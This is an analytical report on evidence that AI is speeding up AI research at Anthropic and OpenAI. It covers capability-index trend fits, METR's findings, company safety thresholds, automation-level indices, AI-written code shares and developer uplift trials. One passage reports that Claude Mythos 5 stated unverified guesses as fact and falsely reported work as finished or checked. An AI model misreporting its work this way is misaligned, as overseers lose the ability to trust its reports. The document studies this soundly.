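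Anthropic looked only at those of its models that set a new record. It fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, then divided the later slope by the earlier. It repeated this with the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the ratio came out between 1.86 and 4.3. The article *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* takes the underlying slopes for two of the three from Anthropic's chart:

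| Break set at | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The earlier slope is nearly the same in both rows, so almost all of the difference between them comes from the later slope. With the break at Opus 4.6, the later line covers only the two months from 5 February to 7 April. An error of 3 points in Mythos Preview's score would change a two-month slope by 18 points a year, more than the earlier slope itself. The same error would change the slope by about 8 points a year over the four and a half months since Opus 4.5, and by only 3 over a full year. Errors of this size are quite possible, since Anthropic later gave Mythos Preview a score of 158.9 with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8.

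The release date matters for the same reason. If Anthropic had finished an identical model a month later, the slope since Opus 4.6 would have been about a third lower. The ratio is least reliable just after a jump, when people most want to know it.

Anthropic tested the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models. It concluded that the trend had bent upwards, but the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method. It was least certain about which benchmarks to include. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made the model's score less precise.

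*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* judges that the jump is probably an outlier. It also considers an unlikely hypothetical, based on the middle of the range, a threefold speed-up, in which time horizons double every month. By the end of 2026, AI would then be completing tasks that take people about five years.

### What caused the jump

Anthropic argued that AI was not the main cause. It interviewed the people responsible for the gains it could identify, and they confirmed that AI had not helped them significantly. The company acknowledged that these interviews were its most direct evidence but also the hardest to back up in public. It also followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Each contribution was real, but smaller or different than it had first seemed. In some cases a person had specified the approach and the model had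 reliably carried it out.

Timing also supports Anthropic's view. Any AI help in building Mythos Preview came mostly from earlier, weaker models, and Mythos Preview's own effect on research could show up only in later models.

Anthropic's estimate of how much productivity gains speed up progress is more open to dispute. Its staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but the company calculated that this sped up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It thought doubling the pace would take about ten times that productivity gain, or roughly fortyfold. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that Ryan Greenblatt expects a fourfold gain to speed up progress by a factor of about 1.75.

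These estimates differ widely on how close a doubling is. Suppose overall progress rises as a fixed power of staff productivity. Anthropic's figures then imply an exponent of about 0.19, so a fourfold gain in productivity makes progress only 1.3 times as fast. Greenblatt's figures imply an exponent of about 0.40, so a gain of five or six times would double the pace.

The jump may also have come from a larger model. According to leaked information, Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier above Anthropic's Opus models, and Greenblatt speculated that Anthropic trained it with about 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. That is close to the industry's long-run trend, but Anthropic may previously have been below the trend and caught up with this model. If so, a similar jump would require another unusually large increase in scale.

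The internal benchmarks could also exaggerate the jump, since Anthropic may work harder to improve on tests that it sees every day. Ramez Naam used a Claude model to convert the AECI scores to Epoch's public scale and found a less impressive gain. His conversion may contain errors, because its value for an older model, Claude 3 Opus, does not match the public one. A bias towards Anthropic's own tests would also produce a bend in the trend only if it had grown over time, because Anthropic scored its earlier models on the same scale and a constant bias would have raised their scores too.

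### A single step or a steeper slope

A one-off advance moves the trend line up, and progress then continues at the old pace. If AI is speeding up research more and more, each new model should be further above the old line than the one before. The models released after Mythos Preview were therefore a better test of this than Mythos Preview's own jump.

The first results after Mythos Preview suggested that its score was a one-time jump. Claude Opus 4.7, which followed nine days later, landed on the old trend, as did Opus 4.8. Neither set a new record, so their scores are weak evidence about the pace at the frontier. In June, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 a score of 161.3, 2.4 points above Mythos Preview. Two months of progress would have added 2.7 points at the old pace and 5.3 at twice that pace. Anthropic considered the 2.4-point gain inconsistent with compounding acceleration.

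In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 was its first Opus model above the old trend, but it saw no further change of slope and called the evidence inconclusive. In September, it put Claude Mythos 5.1 at 162.0 and Mythos 5, on the same updated scale, at 159.5. That is a gain of 2.5 points in 12 weeks, when the expected gain was 3.6 points at the old pace and 7.1 at twice that pace. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had been "a one-time event that shifted the entire trend line upward".

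These comparisons point towards the old pace, but they are weaker evidence than they look. The two forecasts differ by 3.5 points, while the 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 runs from 158.2 to 169.0. Some of the uncertainty affects both models equally and cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other, but three months of data still can't show which pace is right.

In November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. It had access to scores for unreleased models, including three that had finished training between July and October. METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, The Indian Express reports. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) accepts that the public models' scores could reasonably be read as a one-time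 jump, but argues that the unreleased models' scores rule that out.

A rough calculation supports that argument. The jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was about 8 points, estimated by eye, and the old trend would have accounted for 2.6 of them. If progress otherwise stayed at 15.5 points a year, the extra 5.4 points would make the year's growth about 1.35 times the old pace, which is below the low end of METR's interval. Growth at 1.9 times the old pace requires about 14 extra points, so Anthropic must have made other gains besides the Mythos Preview jump.

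When the comparison includes unreleased models, though, it is fair only if every model's date marks the same stage of development. If an analyst dated older models by their release and the newest by the end of training, three months earlier, a year of progress at a steady pace would appear to have taken nine months, and the dating alone would create an apparent speed-up of 1.33 times.

Anthropic's own estimates also rose during the autumn. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 times in the card for a model from its smaller Haiku line. The estimates use many of the same models, and each new data point changes the fitted slope for the whole period, so 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 do not show three successive accelerations within weeks.

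METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Outsiders cannot easily check its finding that AI caused most of the acceleration, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster.

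If METR is right about the cause, its result is strong evidence against the view that automated research will barely speed up AI progress. It is weaker evidence on whether takeoff will be slow or fast, because an average over one year can't show whether the pace is levelling off at twice the old rate or still climbing. If the ratio rose to three or four over the following year without faster growth in computing power, that would be much clearer evidence for a fast takeoff.

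### Company thresholds for accelerated research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework that lists capabilities requiring stronger precautions. All three frameworks cover the automation of AI research, with one test for what AI could do and another for how much it has already sped up progress. Anthropic's wording below comes from its 2026 system cards, and the entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow their 2025 frameworks.

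| Company | What AI could do (leading) | Measured pace of progress (lagging) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, within a factor of five | "Dramatic acceleration" that probably comes from automated AI research, which Anthropic assesses as a sustained doubling attributable to AI |
| OpenAI, "Critical" level | Work as a superhuman research scientist | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
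| Google DeepMind | Fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost | AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, as a result of using AI |

The lagging tests set very different thresholds. A sustained doubling of the pace of progress, if caused by AI, would meet Anthropic's test and might meet Google DeepMind's, which has no fixed number. It would fall well short of OpenAI's, which requires five times the 2024 pace. OpenAI also has a lower level, "High", for AI that helps each of its researchers as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would. Readers therefore need to know a company's definition to interpret an announcement that it has not reached its threshold.

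Anthropic found through September that its models met neither of its tests. For the test of whether models could replace its staff, it relied mainly on daily experience with them. It examined 886 everyday uses of Mythos 5 and found 41 in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact and 16 in which it wrongly reported work as finished or checked. Anthropic had once used automated research tasks to rule out dangerous capability, but recent models beat the highest human standards on nearly all of them, so it now learns little when a model passes.

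One replacement is CoBench, an internal Anthropic test in which a model has to find the causes of the company's past engineering problems using only the records available at the time. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that.

Anthropic used the AECI and internal records to assess acceleration. In its July and September cards, it said AI's help was meaningful but short of a sustained doubling. It warned in September that its indicators lagged, so it would struggle to detect a very recent speed-up. METR's report came two months later, and Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

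Anthropic announced the same conclusion within days, but on different grounds. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which the company said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before, it had written in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both can be true, since the system card assesses a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

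Anthropic relied on expected models, so it didn't have to wait until the data clearly showed a sustained doubling. But this leaves outsiders even less to check, because the decision depends on the company's private forecasts as well as its private records. The filing is still useful evidence, because investors can hold a company to account for what it tells them about risk. However, Anthropic had largely the same information as METR, so the two announcements are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

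### Algorithmic efficiency

Training compute also drives index scores, so a rising slope does not show how fast research itself is improving. Algorithmic efficiency is a more direct measure. It is the factor by which better methods and data reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. Ho and colleagues estimate it with the equation

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *F* is the number of operations used in training, *k* is the gain in capability from more computing power, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, in its LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families. This gave an average of 0.168. They then calculated *b* for leading models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The computing power needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or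 about 6, each year.

The range around that figure is wide, from 1 to 50. Calibrating with LLaMA 2 alone gives a factor of 4 a year, while using LLaMA 3.1 alone gives a factor of 20. When Ho and colleagues looked at models with the best algorithms instead of the highest capability, their central estimate rose to 9, with a range from 3 to 40. An earlier study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found that the computing power needed halves about every eight months, or a factor of roughly 3 a year.

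Because these gains multiply, a doubled pace would turn a factor of 6 a year into a factor of 36, and both lie within the range from 1 to 50. Changing the reference models from LLaMA 2 to LLaMA 3.1 has a slightly larger effect than a real doubling of the pace would, so an analyst cannot treat a higher number in one study than in another as evidence of acceleration.

Using the same method throughout removes only part of the problem. In the equation, the pace of algorithmic progress equals the growth of *C* divided by *k*, minus the growth of log *F*. A wrong *k* distorts only the first term, so it also changes the ratio between two periods. If capability growth doubles from 0.35 to 0.70 units a year while training compute quadruples every year, algorithmic progress appears to speed up nearly sixfold with the *k* from LLaMA 2 (0.20), but only about threefold with the *k* from LLaMA 3.1 (0.12).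 The growth of *b* is uncertain even when *k* is fixed. With the original LLaMA models as the reference, its 95% interval for the whole series runs from 0.12 to 0.48 a year, and splitting the data into two periods to look for a change would leave even fewer models in each.

Companies rarely publish how much computing power they used for recent models, so analysts have to estimate it. If an estimate for a new model is too low by a factor of three, the error adds about 0.18 to *b*, as much as seven months of algorithmic progress would. The method also assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale. If they help more in very large training runs, building bigger models could alone make algorithmic progress appear to speed up.

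The estimates do help in interpreting an index. Ho and colleagues find that leading models gain about 0.55 units of capability a year, and that algorithmic progress alone would add about 0.3 units a year. If algorithmic progress doubled while computing power kept growing as before, the slope of the index would rise by a factor of only about 1.5. For the slope to rise 1.9 times, as METR found at Anthropic, algorithmic progress would have to be about 2.7 times as fast, assuming that algorithms contribute the same share of progress at Anthropic as in the industry. Ho and colleagues give a range of 0.1 to 0.5 units a year for the contribution of algorithms, and across that range the required speed-up would be between two and six times.

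## The share of AI research done by AI inside the companies

Measuring how much of the research AI systems do is a more direct way to check whether AI is improving AI than tracking a capability index, which can rise faster for other reasons. Only the companies hold the records this requires, and both Anthropic and OpenAI published figures in September 2026. Anthropic's figures suggested that its Claude models had come to lead a quarter of its research within six months. OpenAI's figures suggested that its agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, still often needed help with work that takes a person half a day or more.

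### A standard list of research tasks

A claim that AI does some share of the research means little without a list of the tasks involved. Economists who study automation use O\*NET, a database that divides about 1,000 US occupations into tasks. Its closest match to a researcher at an AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". The first task listed for that occupation, to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", could describe almost anything such a researcher does.

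Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed list of more than sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The "running" category includes watching training runs for problems and keeping large computer clusters working. Epoch AI split a task in two if its parts might be automated at very different times. It also made finer divisions in work that depends on "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about how soon AI will acquire it.

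Epoch AI then rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Anthropic uses the same scale for its index and calls the ratings automation levels (AL).

| Level | Role of AI | Role of people |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | None | Do all the work |
| AL1 | Occasionally convenient, for example for looking things up | Work as they did before |
| AL2 | Assists, with meaningful speed-ups to parts of the task | Do most of the steering and review everything |
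| AL3 | Collaborates, doing large chunks of the task | Direct closely, make the decisions and join the pieces together |
| AL4 | Leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct course and approve the result |
| AL5 | Works autonomously from start to finish | Little or no involvement |

Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective and says forecasters would need to know which tasks AI has to take over before an intelligence explosion could start. Some tasks, such as writing memos, may never need automating, since AI systems may have better ways to communicate. If future AI makes progress in ways that don't resemble human research, a list of today's tasks wouldn't include them.

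### Anthropic's automation index

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, describes how Anthropic built its index from its own work records. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 records, including Slack messages, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

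Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that by August, Claude led 26% of the work Anthropic measured (AL4). None had reached AL5, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above, so roughly two-thirds was at AL3, with people still directing it closely.

News reports describe the starting point differently. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) describes the share as "effectively nothing at the start of the year", while *AI is now building AI* (Mint and Raj) gives Anthropic's figure as less than 1% in February. The two are compatible, but the February figure is more precise and means nearly all of the rise took place in six months.

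Even steady progress could produce a rise from 1% to 26% in six months. The index counts the tasks that have crossed the AL4 line, and many can cross at about the same time. Suppose the tasks are spread along the scale in a bell curve that moves up at a constant speed. If the share above the line goes from 1% to 26% in the first six months, it will reach about 85% in the next six. A reading of 85% in February 2027 would therefore not show that automation was speeding up, while a reading of 40% would suggest that the remaining tasks are harder for AI, as a slow takeoff requires.

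The biggest weakness of the index is that Claude rated its own work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. Using a separate Claude as the judge gives limited protection, because models from the same family are likely to share blind spots. The line between AL3 and AL4 is also vague enough that a slightly generous judge could inflate the result. If the judge wrongly rated one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4, the true share of AI-led work would be about 19% instead of 26%.

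A constant bias in the judge's ratings probably explains only part of the rise. If the same judge scored both months and regularly rated AL3 tasks as AL4, it should have put more than 1% of February's work at AL4 too, unless very little work had reached AL3 by then. Outside researchers could check this better by rating a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor key metrics, Raj reports, and intends to publish these measurements regularly.

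The records may also overstate AI's share. An agent logs everything it does in detail, but a researcher may abandon a bad idea without recording it. The tasks come from July, when Claude was already doing much of the work, so some may have been done only because Claude made them easy. Such tasks would raise AI's share even if people still did everything they did before.

Still, the index is an improvement on what Anthropic published earlier in the year. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's survey of how staff used its models provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. METR also criticised the report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. That criticism also applies to the index, because the absence of AL5 work is little evidence of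 how much faster the AL3 and AL4 work has become. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's separate investigation of Anthropic's progress supports the finding that Claude mostly works with people. Staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI's help, not through fully autonomous contributions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR still attributed about 80% of the recent acceleration to AI, though it called that figure very uncertain. AI can account for most of a speed-up while leading only a quarter of the tasks, because work at AL3 also gets faster.

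### OpenAI's automated research intern

On 6 September, OpenAI announced it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. The definition gives no success rate, so a system could meet it even if it often failed or needed help.

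OpenAI's data on everyday use give a better idea of how well the agents work. OpenAI grouped the tasks researchers gave agents by how long a person would need to do them, and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded. Success rates generally rose in several of these groups between January and July. But a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. If agents succeeded at 60% of such tasks, for example, they would complete fewer than 30% without help.

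These success rates cover only tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine. Such tasks are probably easier for AI than the rest, because companies can train models on work that a program can check. The success rate across all research requests may therefore be lower.

Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results as showing little progress on real research, with the agents' 80% horizon (the length of task, measured in human working time, that they complete 80% of the time) staying near 15 minutes. That is hard to reconcile with AI rapidly taking over research, even if the same agents sometimes finish a task that would take a person several days.

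OpenAI also used Epoch AI's six categories to sort the text that its coding agents produced. Every category grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was already the largest in January, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs also rose notably. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the text. This fits OpenAI's statement that people still choose the direction, but the amount of text is a poor measure of who makes the decisions. Deciding to cancel a project takes far less text than writing the code for one, so planning would be a small fraction even if agents made every decision.

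Some of the less formal evidence is harder to inflate. OpenAI's researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those requests have gone instead. Several teams that held office hours to help with experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. In these cases, agents appear to have replaced work that people were doing rather than added more work. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had grown significantly too, so AI may explain only part of the increase.

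### Why the two companies' figures differ

The same task can count as a success in Anthropic's index and a problem in OpenAI's figures. At AL4, a person supervises the agent and corrects its course. If a researcher steps in twice while an agent completes a six-hour task, Anthropic's judge could reasonably rate the task AL4, while OpenAI would count it among those that needed intervention.

Naam's measure is stricter still, because an 80% horizon depends largely on short tasks. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of 15-minute tasks throughout the year, while their success rate on three-hour tasks doubles from 25% to 50%. On the kind of curve METR uses, the 50% horizon triples from one hour to three, but the 80% horizon stays at 15 minutes. Agents can therefore improve rapidly at long tasks without raising the 80% horizon, as long as they keep failing at some short ones. Those failures may have little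 to do with difficulty, for instance when an agent misreads a vague request.

Researchers also give better agents harder work. OpenAI found that they delegated more high-level and longer tasks over the year. Even among tasks that would take a person an hour, some need much more context or judgement than others. If researchers delegate more of these harder tasks, the success rate could stay constant even though the agents have improved.

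But definitions don't explain the whole difference. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines success more like OpenAI does, counting a session only if Claude clearly succeeds without correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. That seems much better than OpenAI's record on long tasks. Anthropic's agents may be more reliable, but the gap could also come from how the sessions were measured. Claude also judged these sessions, and Anthropic grouped them by how open-ended they were, not by how long a person would take. We can't tell from the published figures which explanation is right.

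Anthropic and OpenAI both used parts of Epoch AI's proposal, but not the same parts. Anthropic applied the rating scale to its own list of tasks. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into the proposal's categories, but did not publish ratings of how far AI had automated each one. If both companies rated the same list, outsiders could compare the ratings task by task and see whether the companies agreed about what AI still can't do. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Companies can also choose which measure to publish, and two reasonable measures can give very different impressions.

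### The share of code written by AI

The older and better-known measure is the share of a company's code that AI writes. In 2026 Alphabet put it at 50% of new code at Google. At Anthropic the share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and by May 2026 it was more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase. The latest figure, from Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, is that Claude made more than 90% of code contributions in September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

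These shares don't translate directly into a speed-up. If people write only a tenth of the code, the company is not necessarily producing ten times as much as they could alone. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubted that the gain would be tenfold but would have been surprised by less than fourfold. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a lower estimate, that AI was making research engineering about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026, and later about 1.6 times.

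One reason for the gap is that people use more code when it becomes easier to produce. According to Anthropic's filing, the average volume of code per engineer in the three months to September was more than 45 times the 2024 level. If engineers still wrote as much by hand as in 2024 and Claude wrote the rest, Claude's share would be about 98%, even though it had not replaced any of their coding. The share alone can't show whether AI took over existing work or added new work, or whether the new work was worth doing.

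Anthropic reports that Claude shipped more than 800 fixes in April, which made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. They were clearly useful, but Anthropic lists them among the work that would not have happened without Claude. So counting them as four years of research saved would greatly exaggerate how much faster the company's models improved.

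The volume of code has also grown far faster than any estimate of progress. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but wrote that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The figure for the following quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, though this was an average, so a few engineers running many agents could account for some of the jump. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Code volume is therefore of little use for judging takeoff speed.

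Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing does not define a "contribution", which could be a line or a whole set of changes. The filing also does not state how much of Claude's code goes into use without human edits. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so reporting a high share helps it advertise the product.

### How the remaining human tasks set the pace

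Even if all the extra code were useful, researchers would still spend time on other things. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes the limit this sets:

*speed-up* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original working time that goes to tasks AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster those tasks become. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of the day writing code. If AI makes coding ten times faster, the whole job becomes about 1.6 times as fast, and even instantaneous coding would raise that to only about 1.7. AI's share of the code could therefore go from 90% to 100% with almost no further gain in overall speed.

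Anthropic has already run into this limit. As Claude produced more code, human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. An automated Claude reviewer now also reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase. In a test on past incidents affecting the public Claude website, it would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible, leaving people to find the rest.

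By the same formula, progress could speed up sharply later on. If AI made 90% of the original work instantaneous, the limit on the speed-up would be tenfold. At 95% it would be twentyfold, and at 99% a hundredfold. The few tasks that people still do are therefore very important for takeoff speed, although computing power for experiments would probably become the constraint well before a hundredfold gain.

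Most of these tasks involve judgement, such as choosing a research question or deciding whether to believe a result. Anthropic has tried to test this directly, using 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had pursued an unproductive direction. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A separate Claude that knew how the session ended then compared its choice with the researcher's. Opus 4.5 made the better choice 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic selected moments when the researcher had gone wrong, these results don't mean that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The improvement between models is more meaningful, although the judge was also a Claude model.

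Anthropic has also let Claude run a whole research project, on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. Claude agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

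Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that AI's poor judgement may not hold AI research back much. It points out that major new ideas are years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If setting the direction takes only a few percent of the work, each researcher could steer far more of it. That is plausible for engineering, where a failed run is easy to notice, but less convincing for open-ended research, where a person may have to read each result closely to tell whether it is wrong. If agents produce ten times as many results and researchers can check only twice as many, much of the extra work will either wait for review or enter the next model unchecked.

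## How much faster AI makes researchers and engineers

Anthropic's engineers merge many times more code than they did in 2024, but the company's models are not improving many times faster. Part of the gain is lost at each step between writing code and building a better model. Uplift, the usual name for the gain, is how many times faster people work with AI than without it. Estimates for late 2025 and 2026 range from barely above 1 to 13, largely because they measure different things.

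### From one task to the pace of AI progress

Suppose AI makes 60% of a researcher's work ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. By Amdahl's law, a project that used to take 100 hours now takes 46, so it goes only about 2.2 times faster.

The table follows this example through four quantities that people often call "productivity".

| Quantity | What it compares | In the example |
|---|---|---|
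| Speed on one task | Time to finish the task with and without AI | 10 times |
| Output per person | Useful work a person gets done in a week | 2.2 times |
| Acceleration of research labour | How fast the whole staff would have to work, without AI, to achieve as much | At most 2.2 times |
| Acceleration of AI progress | How quickly the company's models improve | About 1.4 times |

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt, defines labour acceleration. Labour is four times as fast if a company would be equally happy with its current AI tools or with no AI and staff who did four hours' work in every hour, meetings included. Greenblatt considers this speedup much more valuable than having four times as many people. In the example, labour acceleration reaches 2.2 only if nobody has to wait for a colleague to review the extra work.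 AI progress speeds up less than labour because research also needs computing power for experiments. The figure of 1.4 comes from Greenblatt's formula, explained below.

### METR's randomised trials

Randomised trials give the cleanest evidence on task speed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for METR with 16 developers. They listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. Because the developers defined the tasks before the flip, producing longer code or splitting one job into several could not make AI look more productive.

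The developers' tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Machine learning experts had predicted a 38% saving and economists 39%.

The slowdown occurred with early-2025 tools, among developers who knew their code very well and worked on projects with strict quality standards. Fewer than half of them had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence that five contributed. They warned that the result did not show that AI was useless elsewhere or that later models would fail to help the same developers. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed is more relevant today than the slowdown. They thought they were working 1.25 times as fast with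 AI when they were working 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. This time AI appeared to help, with tasks taking the returning developers 18% less time (between 38% less and 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (between 15% less and 9% more). *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, describes the estimate for the original developers as essentially unchanged. This appears to be a sign error, since the estimate went from 19% more time in the first trial to 18% less in the second.

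METR calls the new data only very weak evidence of how much the tools have improved. More developers now refuse to work without AI, so the trial leaves out the keenest AI users. Between 30% and 50% of the participants also held back some tasks from the trial because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

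Withholding even a few such tasks can hide most of the gain. For example, a developer might have nine two-hour tasks, on which AI saves a tenth of the time, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. Across all ten, AI reduces the work from 38 hours to about 18. If the developer withheld the long task, the trial would measure a saving of only 10%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. It had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged people who dislike working without AI from taking part. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to report how long each task had taken.

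METR is considering several new designs for its trials. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would prevent developers from holding any back, but they would no longer be doing their own work. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would make recruitment even more selective. Such trials become harder and more expensive to run as AI becomes more useful, so they are unlikely to give governments clear measurements during a fast takeoff.

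### What people report about their own work

Surveys cost less than experiments and can reach people who would refuse to give up AI for one. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates for *value* were only 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the question's wording. One version asked how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would need to replace them.

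METR had expected the estimates of speed to be higher than those of value, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. A researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of the two days it would have taken by hand. But without AI the researcher wouldn't have built the dashboard, and the project may hardly need it.

Even the answers about value may be too high. METR examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could find public work by only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample was far from random.

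The median respondent estimated the value gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. By these estimates the gain keeps growing, but more slowly, although they come from the same people whose estimates are in doubt. METR would like to repeat the survey with the same participants, which would show whether their forecasts match what they later report.

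Records of AI use avoid some errors of memory, but they don't measure how valuable the work was. METR (2026) analyzed coding sessions from seven of its technical staff in January 2026 and estimated that AI had made the tasks they used it for between about 1.5 and 13 times faster. The researcher responsible considered these figures a soft upper bound and thought the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

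### Output in company records

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company for 28 months as it adopted AI. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) merged per engineer within a year. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, and its main comparisons used the 564 developers who were active for at least three months.

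Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, an increase of 109%. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it. They also compared developers with coworkers in the same month, to remove the effect of changes that affected everyone. Their main estimate is that using AI raised a developer's output by 46%. Two stricter methods, which compared AI users only with developers who had not yet adopted it, gave gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate the effect, because they attribute much of the rise in early 2026 to changes that affected everyone instead of to AI.

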